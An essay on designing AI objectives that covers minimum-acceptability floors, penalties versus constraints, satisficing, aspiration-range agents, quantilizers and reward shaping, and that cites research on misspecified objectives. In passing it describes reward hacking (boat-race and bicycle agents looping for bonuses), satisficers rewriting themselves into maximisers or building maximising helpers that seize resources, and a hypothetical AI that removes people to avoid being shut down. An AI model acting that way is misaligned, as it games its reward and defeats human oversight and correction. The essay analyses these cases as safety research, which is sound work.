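A sudden drop in utility below a threshold can lead to a different choice than a minimum probability of reaching that threshold. Suppose the utility of a delivery equals the number of tons delivered, but is 0 below two tons. One plan is certain to deliver two tons. A second has a 30% chance of delivering ten tons and otherwise delivers one. Their expected utilities are 2 and 3, so a planner that maximises expected utility picks the second plan, even though it will probably fail to deliver two tons. A planner that must have at least a 90% chance of delivering two tons picks the first.

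Traditional planners score all successful plans the same, so they treat the whole goal as a minimum and give no credit for exceeding it. Haddawy and Hanks counted 67 papers with planning algorithms at three conferences in the 1990s and found that 55 of them defined success this way. They had shown earlier that maximising the chance of reaching a goal is guaranteed to agree with maximising expected utility only if utility has just two levels, one for success and one for failure. A planner that only maximises its chance of delivering two tons of rocks gives no value to delivering a third.

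### What happens to things an objective omits

A terminal goal needs minimum acceptability conditions because whoever writes it will probably leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four scores, but users have limited attention, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. In the paper's simulation, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls.

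To see why, suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can go below 0. The table shows where the system ends up under different instructions.

| Instruction | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Maximise revenue plus engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, keeping the other two at 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
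| The same, keeping the other two at 4 or more | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Maximise all four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The system gives up all diversity and well-being because they use attention that could produce slightly more revenue, even if that extra revenue is worth almost nothing to the designers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. The state of the world, s, has L attributes, such as the four scores, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, which they write as C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. U and C are continuous, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A machine is given a continuous objective that rises with each of J attributes, where J < L, and it maximizes that objective.

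The theorem also assumes that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are possible and at least that good,

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, the machine will bring utility down to u or below, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. (If the objective never settles, utility may recover in between, but it keeps coming back down.) This is true whichever J attributes the designer chose and however the machine optimises.

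Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without the compactness assumption. Suppose someone has 10 in total in two bank accounts, can overdraw either one without charge, and cares only about the total. A manager who maximises the balance of one account can transfer money out of the other forever without making the owner any poorer. The guarantee also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, no score can go below 0, so the true value falls only to 14.1. The theorem is therefore a warning about powerful optimisers in a world where the omitted things can get very bad, and it doesn't show that every incomplete objective leads to disaster.

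One of their remedies is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, which amounts to a maintenance condition. If the objective correctly values the other attributes, any gain in the objective is then a gain in true utility. But in the table this remedy prevents any improvement, because the system has no spare attention. A floor of 4 allows sensible trade-offs and brings the true value close to its maximum. Any floor from 3 to 6 gives a true value above 18, so the level doesn't have to be exact.

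Floors don't protect things that nobody thought of. A designer who has never considered the community's well-being will leave it out of both the floors and the objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Floors are more useful for things that designers know about but can't value precisely, because it is often easier to recognise an unacceptable level of something than to say how much revenue one unit of it is worth.

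Listing several goals doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Anna and Ben are stranded on an island, and each has time for only one job. They do best if one hunts and the other builds a shelter, and it doesn't matter who does which. "Anna builds a shelter" and "Ben builds a shelter" are therefore each part of a best plan, but not the same one. If someone lists both as goals, the pair can achieve every goal and still starve, because neither has time to hunt.

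Checking the goals one at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each belongs to a good plan. It is safer to check whether every plan that achieves all the goals would be acceptable. This list fails that test, so it needs a minimum requirement of enough food for two people. With that requirement added, no plan can satisfy the list, and Anna and Ben can find this out before they get hungry.

### How floors pass from goals to sub-goals

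A sub-goal needs a minimum acceptable result because the next step can begin only if the previous one went well enough. For example, a baker who comes home with a teaspoon of cocoa has fetched cocoa, but not enough for a cake. When the terminal goal has a minimum acceptable probability of success, the sub-goals usually need higher minimum probabilities.

Suppose a plan has three independent stages, all of which must succeed, and its overall chance of success must be at least 0.9. If the stages are equally reliable, each must succeed with a probability p such that p³ ≥ 0.9, so p must be at least about 0.966. If each stage succeeds with probability 0.9, the plan has an overall chance of only 0.9³ = 0.729. If two stages reach 0.99, the third needs only about 0.918.

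The stages may not be independent. If each of the three has a 0.1 chance of failing, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 0.7, if no two ever fail together, to 0.9, if all three always do. A cautious planner can instead divide the acceptable chance of failure among the stages. If the three chances add up to no more than 0.1, the plan will succeed with probability at least 0.9 however the failures are related. With an equal split, each stage needs a success probability of about 0.967, which is hardly more than before.

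*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that divides a minimum requirement in this way. One of its tasks is to get through a labyrinth without touching the lava in some of the rooms, with a success probability of at least 0.95. A separate learner handles each part of the route. The learner's subtask specifies the states where it may start, the states where it should finish, and a time limit.

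Every state in which a subtask can finish must be a valid starting state for the same later subtasks. The sub-goal "B on C" in the three-block problem fails this test if the next subtask needs A to be clear, since C may still be on A. The planner then has to describe the finishing states more narrowly.

Each learner must also meet its minimum probability of success from every permitted starting state, not just on average. Wherever one learner finishes, the next then has at least its required probability of success, so the learners don't need to be independent. Neary and colleagues prove that if every learner meets its minimum, the whole system succeeds at least as often as a simple model of the route predicts. When the route is a fixed series of rooms, that prediction is the product of the minimum probabilities.

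The program looks for the minimum success rates with the smallest sum that still allow some route to meet the overall requirement. It then trains a learner, estimates its success rate from trial runs, and recalculates. If a learner uses up its training budget and succeeds only 90% of the time, the program sets 0.9 as that learner's upper limit. It may then raise the minimum for other learners or choose another route, and if no route can reach 0.95, it reports that the problem is infeasible. In the experiments, the system avoided difficult subtasks and didn't train learners it didn't need. The learners' true chances of success are unknown, so in practice the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

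The floor on the goal can also determine which sub-goals are worth pursuing. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, describe a robot that has to pick up a block. The attempt works 95% of the time if its gripper is dry and 50% of the time if it is wet, and there is a 0.7 chance that the gripper is dry at the start. Simply trying to pick up the block succeeds with probability

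0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

If the minimum acceptable chance of picking up the block is 0.8, the robot can ignore whether its gripper is dry, but if the minimum is 0.9, it needs to do more. Drying the gripper works 80% of the time, which raises the chance that it is dry to 0.94 and the chance of picking up the block to 0.923. In this model, a second independent attempt without drying the gripper would also meet the 0.9 minimum, bringing the chance of success to about 0.923.

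Minimum conditions on a goal don't all pass to its sub-goals in the same way. The stages of a plan have to share a limit on the chance of failure, so more risk at one stage leaves less for the others. A maintenance condition applies in full to every stage. If vaccines must stay cold all day, the people who unload, store and pack them must each keep them cold.

Some sub-goals also shouldn't receive separate credit. Haddawy and Hanks consider a truck that must be both loaded and fuelled by seven in the morning. Giving a planner half a point for each would count a full tank in an empty truck as half a success, even though it is useless. They therefore treat the two as parts of a single goal that is worth 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. Goals can be separate if the value of achieving one doesn't depend on achieving the other, even if one makes the other harder to achieve. For example, having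 the truck at the depot by noon and having it clean can be separate goals, even if the only road is muddy and no plan can achieve both.

### Floors and penalties

A designer could subtract a penalty from the objective instead of setting a minimum condition. Suppose plan A scores 10 on the objective and has a 0.2 chance of a serious accident, while plan B scores 7 and has a 0.01 chance. The table compares a penalty of 20 times the chance of an accident with a limit of 0.05 on that chance.

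| Plan | Reward | Risk | Reward minus penalty | The same, with rewards multiplied by ten | Within the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 6 | 96 | No |
| B | 7 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 69.8 | Yes |

The penalty leads to B at first, but to A once the rewards are ten times larger. The risk limit leads to B both times. If the designer had merely started counting in pence instead of ten-pence coins, the switch to A would be an obvious mistake. If the plans had really become ten times more valuable, a higher risk might be reasonable, but the designer would probably want to decide that openly.

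Multiplying the penalty by ten would fix this case, but even a carefully chosen penalty can't always replace a floor. Suppose there is also a plan C that earns 7.5 with a risk of exactly 0.05. C is the best of the three plans within the limit, but no penalty would give it the highest score, because A scores higher than C at any penalty below about 16.7 per unit of risk, and B scores higher than C at any penalty above 12.5.

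Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that this happens wherever the curve of available trade-offs bends inwards. They also object to fixed penalties because nobody can tell from the size of a penalty what level the result will reach. When they wanted a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero, they had to train it seven times before they found a suitable penalty.

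Their alternative is a penalty that changes during training. It rises while the network violates the limit and falls when the network meets it with room to spare. In a second experiment, a program had to sort examples into two classes and give one of the classes an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values to set how quickly the adjustable penalty changes, 15 worked. The adjustable method was also 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a designer might have found a good fixed penalty with a finer search.

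With the adjustable penalty, the designer still states the limit itself. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post from 2020, sets out the standard form of such problems. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual reinforcement-learning arrangement of states, actions and rewards.) As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, the agent has several reward functions, r₀, r₁, …, rₙ, and has to

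maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n,

where π is a policy and Vᵢ(π) is the total reward rᵢ that it can expect, with later rewards discounted as usual. To limit the risk in the example, let r₁ be −1 if an accident happens and 0 otherwise, and set θ₁ to −0.05. Leaving out the discount, A scores −0.2 and fails, while B scores −0.01 and passes. A designer can express a maintenance condition by giving a reward of −1 in every forbidden state and setting the floor to 0.

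The best policy for such a problem may have to choose at random. Suppose an agent limited to plans A and B picks A at random 21% of the time and B otherwise. Its overall risk is just under 0.05, and its expected reward is about 7.63, compared with 7 for B alone. No fixed penalty makes this mixture score higher than every other option. At a penalty of about 15.8, A, B and all mixtures of them score the same, and at any other penalty one of the plans alone is best.

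Few people who ask for a risk below 0.05 would be pleased with an agent that sometimes takes a risk of 0.2. If they want each plan to be safe, they have to apply the limit to each plan, not the average. The blog post also argues against random choices because they are hard to explain and account for in applications such as self-driving cars. But ruling them out makes the problem harder, because deciding whether any policy without random choices meets all the floors is NP-hard, like finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks.

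### Whether a correct utility function would be enough

Someone might object that floors are only a patch for a badly written objective. If the utility function valued every outcome correctly, including accidents and ruined kitchens, maximising expected utility would already make every trade-off correctly. A floor can only remove options, so it would leave the choice unchanged or make it worse. The objection holds for an agent whose utilities and probabilities are all correct.

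Designers are rarely in that position. The recommendation system's designers don't know exactly how much diversity is worth, but they can rule out a system with none. A floor limits the damage if the rest of the objective is wrong, and it gives other people something to check. Ramirez and colleagues note that lowering a stated floor visibly changes what the designer is asking for, while lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning.

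Another technical question is whether a single reward can express every goal. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising the expected total of one reward is enough to describe all goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the conditions that someone's goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that a fixed reward for each state and action cannot express every goal in a large class that includes constrained problems.

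Anyone who ranks a mixture of plans A and B above both plans can't be maximising expected utility, because the mixture's expected utility is an average of the two plans' and so can't be higher than both. A defender of utility functions could reply that such a person should work out how bad an accident would be and then choose between A and B, which seems right if the person can work it out. The risk limit makes more sense as an instruction to a machine whose estimates may be wrong than as a description of what an ideal agent would want.

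### Trade-offs that floors forbid

Floors can also be too strict. A risk limit of 0.05 rules out a plan with a risk of 0.051, even if it would save a thousand lives. If a warehouse must never go above 75 degrees, its doors can't be opened to the fire brigade on a hot day. Haddawy and Hanks give more ordinary examples, such as someone who wants three library books but would still like two if the third is out, or who wants a job done by noon but wouldn't mind if it was slightly late.

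Many so-called requirements are like this, and a penalty or a graded utility function suits them better. Ramirez and colleagues recommend floors only for non-negotiable requirements, and accept penalties for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. One way to tell the difference is to ask what would change just below the floor. Less than two tons of rocks is useless, so there is a good reason to put the floor at two. If nobody can explain why a risk of 0.05 is acceptable and 0.051 isn't, the number is probably a rough guess.

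A roughly guessed floor can still be useful, as speed limits are, but it is safer to set it well below the levels that reasonable plans reach. The designer can then use the ordinary objective for most trade-offs and keep the floor for cases where something has clearly gone wrong. In the recommendation example, a floor of 4 still lets the system trade nearly half of the original diversity for revenue. For rare emergencies, it may be better to let a person lift the floor than to write every exception into it.

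### Floors that no plan can meet

Several floors may each be reasonable but impossible to meet together. In the recommendation example, the system can keep diversity at 8 or well-being at 8, but not both, because 8² + 8² is 128 and the limit is 100. Penalties avoid this problem because they always rank one plan above another, but a system that uses them can break a requirement without anyone learning that the requirements could not all be met.

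An agent with floors can sometimes detect the conflict before it acts. Neary and colleagues' program stops when no set of floors for the subtasks would satisfy the overall requirement. With the adjustable penalties that Ramirez and colleagues recommend, a penalty that never stops growing often means the network can't meet the limit. A growing penalty isn't proof of this, however, and a network that meets a limit on its training data may still break it on new data.

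When floors conflict, one option is to rank them. Haddawy and Hanks describe goals in which satisfying one condition always matters more than satisfying all the conditions ranked below it. A planner can then compare two plans on the most important condition first and go on to the next only if they tie. The designer might put avoiding injuries first, keeping the vaccines cold second and finishing on time third.

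A system that can't meet all its minimum conditions can also stop and ask someone which one to relax. This is often sensible for a program that recommends videos, but stopping can itself violate a minimum condition. An aircraft that can't meet both its schedule and its fuel reserve has to keep flying while somebody decides, so its designers need to choose in advance which condition to relax.

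## Agents that aim for an acceptable range

A floor rules out results that are too low, but the agent can still try to get as much as possible above it. An agent could instead stop trying for more once a result is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing in the 1950s. For example, someone looking for an apartment may decide what rent, size and location are acceptable, view apartments until one meets that standard, and take it. The standard is called the searcher's aspiration level.

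Satisficing saves effort, and often there is no practical alternative. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies Simon's idea to AI agents, which generally can't work out the best policy over all possible futures. The paper suggests judging their decisions by the information, time and resources they had. People also build satisficing into programs without being told to. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs that computer science students wrote to search for a product or play Monopoly. The students were graded on performance and could use unlimited computing power, but none of their programs calculated the exact optimum. Independent judges found that about three quarters of the programs dealt with the most urgent variables first, stopped at a satisfactory result,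 and lowered their targets when necessary.

### Why a satisficer can still choose an extreme plan

Simon's rule specifies when an agent should stop searching, but not which plans it should consider first or which acceptable plan it should prefer. Suppose an agent needs at least nine paperclips. It could buy a box of ten, or it could melt down every car in town to make millions of paperclips. Both plans meet the requirement, so if the agent considers melting the cars first, it can stop searching and choose that plan.

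*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 blog post by Stuart Armstrong, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target level of expected utility by becoming a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to work out the details. Expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser in charge as with a satisficer, unless other agents penalise it for being a maximiser. If the original plan was complicated and the rewriting is simple, the agent can reach its target more easily by rewriting itself.

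This shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, which isn't quite the same as wanting it. A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally, who aims for an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would turn down the nine and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as one.

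Another commenter replied that she could choose her whole strategy before the toss, including turning down the nine. That seems right, and she would then behave like a maximiser only because nine is the highest average any strategy can give her. With a target of 8.5, she could accept the first prize. Satisficing therefore offers less protection the closer the target is to the maximum.

It also matters whether the target applies to the average or to each result. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives ten on average, so it meets a target of nine in expectation, although the agent will almost certainly end up with none. A designer could avoid this by counting no more than nine paperclips in any outcome before taking the average. But an agent with this capped utility function is still a maximiser, and it always has a reason to become slightly more certain that it has nine paperclips, perhaps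 by counting them over and over.

### Hitting a target in expectation

A satisficer still treats more as better, even if it stops early. SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, instead gives its agents an aspiration range, which is an interval or set of acceptable results to aim for rather than a maximum. The project's example is a system told to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. An upper limit also rules out melting down the cars. If the range is nine to eleven paperclips, making millions is no more acceptable than making none.

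Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, starts with a single target instead of a range. The agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to the target. In the simplest case, it chooses once between an action worth 2 and an action worth 8, and its target is 5. It takes the higher action with probability

p = (target − lower value) / (higher value − lower value) = (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5,

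so it chooses each action half the time and gets 5 on average. With a target of 4, it would choose the higher action only a third of the time.

Most tasks take several steps, and chance affects what happens at each one. The agent then needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of every result of every action. It uses the model as follows:

1. Working back from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action.
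2. It checks that the target lies between the lowest and highest totals for the starting state. If it doesn't, no policy can meet the target.
3. It gives each available action a target of its own. This is the current target if the action can still achieve it, and otherwise the nearest total that the action can achieve.
4. It picks one action whose own target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower, and chooses between them at random with the probability p that makes the average come out right.
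5. It carries out the chosen action, sees which state follows, and sets a new target for that state. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

It then repeats the last three steps until the task ends.

Heitzig's example is a household robot that has to buy apples. It can walk to the market, stay at home, or take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of getting there before closing time. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose the target is 2.5 apples, which makes sense as an average over many trips.

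| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | The action's own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot considers walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it considers the bus and staying at home, it always takes the bus, because it can meet the target exactly that way. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, so it buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. If the bus is late, the robot gets none. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

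Heitzig and his co-authors prove that this always works if the model is correct and the starting target is achievable. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. An action's lowest expected total is the average, over the states that may follow, of what the agent gains on the way plus the lowest total from there. Its highest expected total is calculated the same way, using the highest total from each state. So if the agent aims a quarter of the way up the range in every state that may follow, the action's expected total is a quarter of the way up its own range, as required.

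The method also works for a range such as "between 24 and 28 apples". The agent passes on a range instead of a number and never gives an action a range wider than the agent's current range, so any mixture of the two chosen actions stays within the acceptable range.

### Ranges for several things at once

Few real tasks involve only one quantity. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to any number of criteria. One of their examples is to buy ten pieces of fruit, either apples or oranges, for no more than one euro each. If a is the number of apples, o the number of oranges and c the cost, the acceptable set contains every combination with

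a ≥ 0, o ≥ 0 and c ≤ a + o = 10.

The agent never combines fruit and money into one score. Whoever sets the task makes the trade-offs by deciding what to include in the set.

The set of acceptable averages has to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any random mixture of two policies with acceptable averages therefore also has an acceptable average. "All apples or all oranges, but no mixture" doesn't give a convex set, because tossing a coin between ten apples and ten oranges gives an average of five of each, which is a mixture.

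With one criterion, the achievable averages form an interval. With several, they form a many-sided shape that may be too complicated to calculate, so the agent uses a simpler shape inside it. For d criteria, it finds d + 1 reference policies whose averages surround an acceptable point, so two criteria give the three corners of a triangle. For each action it is considering, the agent then moves the acceptable set, shrinking it if necessary, until it fits inside the corresponding triangle. It picks one action freely and picks others that move the averages towards each corner to compensate. It then chooses randomly among them, making the freely picked action as probable as the target allows.

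Dima and colleagues say that the method's computation grows linearly with the number of possible combinations of a state, an action and a next state, and polynomially with the number of criteria. Comparing whole policies would take much more computation, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They couldn't prove how many attempts it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in their experiments with random environments, the number seemed to grow roughly in proportion to the number of criteria. These experiments tested speed, not whether the agent behaved safely. The method assumes that the agent has a complete model and can never return to an earlier state.

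Acceptable ranges suit sub-goals especially well. Dima and colleagues point out that even an agent that maximises its overall objective could give its subtasks acceptable ranges. A baker who wants the best possible cake could send an assistant for 50 to 60 grams of cocoa, costing no more than five euros and arriving within the hour. The assistant would have no reason to buy all the shop's stock. These ranges still wouldn't protect the eggs on the counter, because they cover only the cocoa's weight, price and arrival time.

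### How the agent uses its freedom

Usually only one policy, or a few very similar ones, maximises an objective, while many policies can keep it within an acceptable range. SatisfIA's main idea is to use this freedom to choose a safe policy. Satisficing also leaves some freedom, but Simon's rule doesn't cover how to use it.

Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to or malfunctioned. An agent that avoids states where this measure is high is less able to cause chaos, whatever its task. Another measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default, such as what people usually do in the same situation.

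These criteria don't need a detailed account of human values, but somebody still has to choose them, and sensible ones can have odd results. Heitzig tested three simple criteria meant to avoid extreme actions. The agent in the test can gather or eat up to six apples a day and has to finish the week with fourteen.

| What the agent keeps small | Apples gathered each day |
|---|---|
| Distance of its target from the middle of what the action can still achieve | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
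| The number gathered or eaten that day | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| The sum of both measures | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more at some point |

All three agents gathered the maximum number of apples on at least one day, although two a day would have been enough. Heitzig attributes this to the criteria, which cover only the next step. The measure of unpredictability covers later steps too, but that doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

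An agent that strictly minimised an imperfect safety measure would again be optimising the wrong objective. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend choosing partly at random, with each action's probability proportional to

exp(−β × the action's safety penalty),

where β sets how strongly the agent prefers safe actions. This has a drawback of its own. With β at 1, an agent choosing between actions with penalties of 0 and 5 takes the worse one about 0.7% of the time. If it faces the same choice a thousand times, it will almost certainly take the worse action at least once. That may be fine for a clumsy action but not for a disastrous one, which the designer should forbid outright.

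### Gambles, helpers and conflicts

The guarantee covers only the average result. An agent meant to warm the planet by one degree on average could toss a coin to decide whether to cool it by nine degrees or warm it by eleven. Heitzig warns similarly that the most obvious way to hit a target is to decide at random whether to maximise or minimise for the rest of the task. An agent controlling the climate this way might choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The step-by-step method tends to keep actions more moderate, but its guarantee would still allow such a gamble.

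For the weekly apples, the average may be all that matters, because a shortage one week makes up for a surplus the next. For anything people can do only once, the acceptable set also needs to limit probabilities. Dima and colleagues show how to do this by making "the event happens" one of the criteria, worth 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that the criterion's average is the event's probability. The designer could require no more than a 1% chance of ending outside the range of zero to two degrees, which rules out the coin toss. But the remaining 1% could include an ice age, so an ice age needs its own, much stricter limit. As with floors, the designer has to think of each disaster in advance.

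An agent that doesn't maximise anything may still create something that does. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this was the real danger of satisficing, since building a maximising helper to gather resources is often a simple way to reach a target, and the helper may carry on after the target is met. An upper limit gives the agent a reason not to build a helper that makes as many paperclips as it can, but the agent could still build one that maximises the probability of having between nine and eleven. That helper might take over the town to make sure nobody touches the paperclips. Heitzig's team acknowledges that its agents would need a further rule against causing others to maximise, and leaves that problem for later.

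Even a limited target can bring an agent into conflict with people. Another commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips, but which expects people to shut it down before it finishes and so decides to get rid of them. A member of the project agreed that this problem is serious and that aspiration ranges don't solve it, and said that a safe system should refuse such a task. The team presents its method as only one possible part of a safety plan.

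The method is also hard to apply to most current AI systems. It needs a fixed decision rule, separate from the model of the world, so that people can prove things about the rule. Large neural networks learn both together, and telling such a network to aim for a range doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed another alternative to maximising, called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people might normally take, and ranks these actions by expected score. It then chooses at random from the top few per cent, following the base distribution within that group. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the one with the highest score would in fact be disastrous. A maximiser always chooses that plan, while a quantilizer that uses the top 10% chooses among 100 plans and so picks it 1% of the time.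 In general, using the top 10% makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

The protection is weaker when bad outputs that the score overrates are already common in the base distribution. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this by applying a bounded method that resembles a quantilizer to an example with five possible outputs and two faulty scores. The true reward started at 0.31. When the score overrated bad outputs that were rare, the bounded method raised the true reward to 0.60. Under less restricted optimisation, it peaked at 0.67 but then fell to 0.40. When the score overrated a bad output that was already common, the bounded method lowered the true reward to 0.04.

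*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising a faulty score harder either always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single best point and then hurts. In the last case, an agent that stopped at the best point would do better than a maximiser, but finding that point requires knowing the true reward.

A quantilizer's designer has to supply a base distribution in which dangerous plans are rare, and choosing among whole plans this way soon becomes impractical when a task has many steps. An aspiration-based agent works one step at a time, but its designer has to supply the acceptable range and the safety criteria. Dima and colleagues combine some advantages of both by having the agent choose partly at random among acceptable actions, reasoning that a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

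### When the target is out of reach

Heitzig's agent has a model of its environment, so it can check in advance whether it can meet its target. An agent that learns by trial and error can't do this, and may keep searching for a way to meet an impossible target.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study this with a row of slot machines that each pay 1 or nothing, with unknown probabilities. The agent aims for a machine whose average payment reaches a level S. It gives each machine the value

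share of past plays × (average payment so far − S)

and plays the one with the highest value. If a machine has an average above S, playing it more often raises its value, so the agent tends to stay with it. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025), which builds on the same rule, describes this as switching from exploring to exploiting as soon as an action exceeds the aspiration level. If every machine is below S, the agent favours those it has played least.

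For example, suppose S is 0.6. The agent has played machine A 80 times with an average of 0.5 and machine B 20 times with an average of 0.3. Their values are 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06, so the agent plays B, even though A has the higher average. If S were 0.45, A's value would be 0.04 and B's would be −0.03, so the agent would play A.

Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight machines and measured regret, the total expected payment that an agent loses by not always playing the best machine. When S was halfway between the true averages of the best two machines, the satisficing agent had less regret than SAT-UCB⁺, another satisficing method. When S was 1, which was practically unattainable, the agent never settled on one machine, and its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of plays. Even then, a version that lowered S based on its results had less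 regret than SAT-UCB⁺.

To set the fixed level that gave the good result, somebody had to already know how well the best two machines paid. The lowering rule is more useful in practice, but Shinriki and colleagues tested it only on machines whose probabilities never change, and haven't proved it is the best rule.

They also show that the agent makes the same choices as one that estimates each machine's payment by

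(1 − share of plays) × S + share of plays × average payment so far.

In a test with the target S at 0.6, the agent stopped playing a machine that paid 20% of the time, and its estimate for that machine gradually rose towards 0.6. This happened because the target counted for more as the machine's share of plays fell, not because the agent had forgotten any results. Simple decision theory separates what an agent wants from what it believes, but this estimate mixes them. The estimate helps the agent decide what to try next, but it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

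Whether an agent should lower its target depends on why it has that target. A person who can't find a large apartment at a low rent can sensibly settle for a smaller one, but a refrigeration system that can't keep vaccines cold shouldn't switch to a warmer target. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that satisficing thresholds may have to change when conditions change or when experience shows that they were set badly. An agent could therefore adjust its targets within limits set by its designers, and ask a person before lowering a minimum that protects anyone else.

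## What happens when a sub-goal is rewarded as an end

An agent will go wrong if it is rewarded for the wrong things, whether it maximises its reward or aims for an acceptable range. A common mistake is to reward a sub-goal as if it were valuable in itself. Designers sometimes do this on purpose to help an agent learn. It can also happen by accident when an agent works out the reward from people's choices.

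### Bonuses for making progress

A program that learns by trial and error has little to learn from until it first earns a reward. A robot footballer rewarded only for scoring may play for a very long time before it scores by chance, so its designers may add a reward for getting the ball. Course slides from Brown University (2024) use this example to warn that the robot may earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

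In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. Similarly, a program in a boat-racing game earned reward for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle past the same targets without finishing a lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a type of bonus that avoids such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from s to s′ then earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus of

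F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the usual discount. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back. Ng and colleagues prove that the best policies with this bonus are exactly the best policies without it.

Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the paper, illustrates this with a bicycle on a row of four places that leads to a goal. Each move earns a reward of -1, except the last move, into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. The designer could add a flat bonus of 3 for each of the first three moves towards the goal, or could instead give the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a potential of 9.

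| Bonus | One move forward | One move back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Flat bonus of 3 for moving forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Change in potential | 2 | −4 | −2 |

With the flat bonus, the bicycle gains 1 every time it goes forward and back, so it gets more reward by repeating this forever than by collecting the 100. With potentials, it loses the 3 whenever it returns, so each loop reduces its total reward by 2, just as it did without any bonus.

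The same thing happens on longer routes. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, every potential in between cancels, and the bonuses add up to

γⁿ × Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

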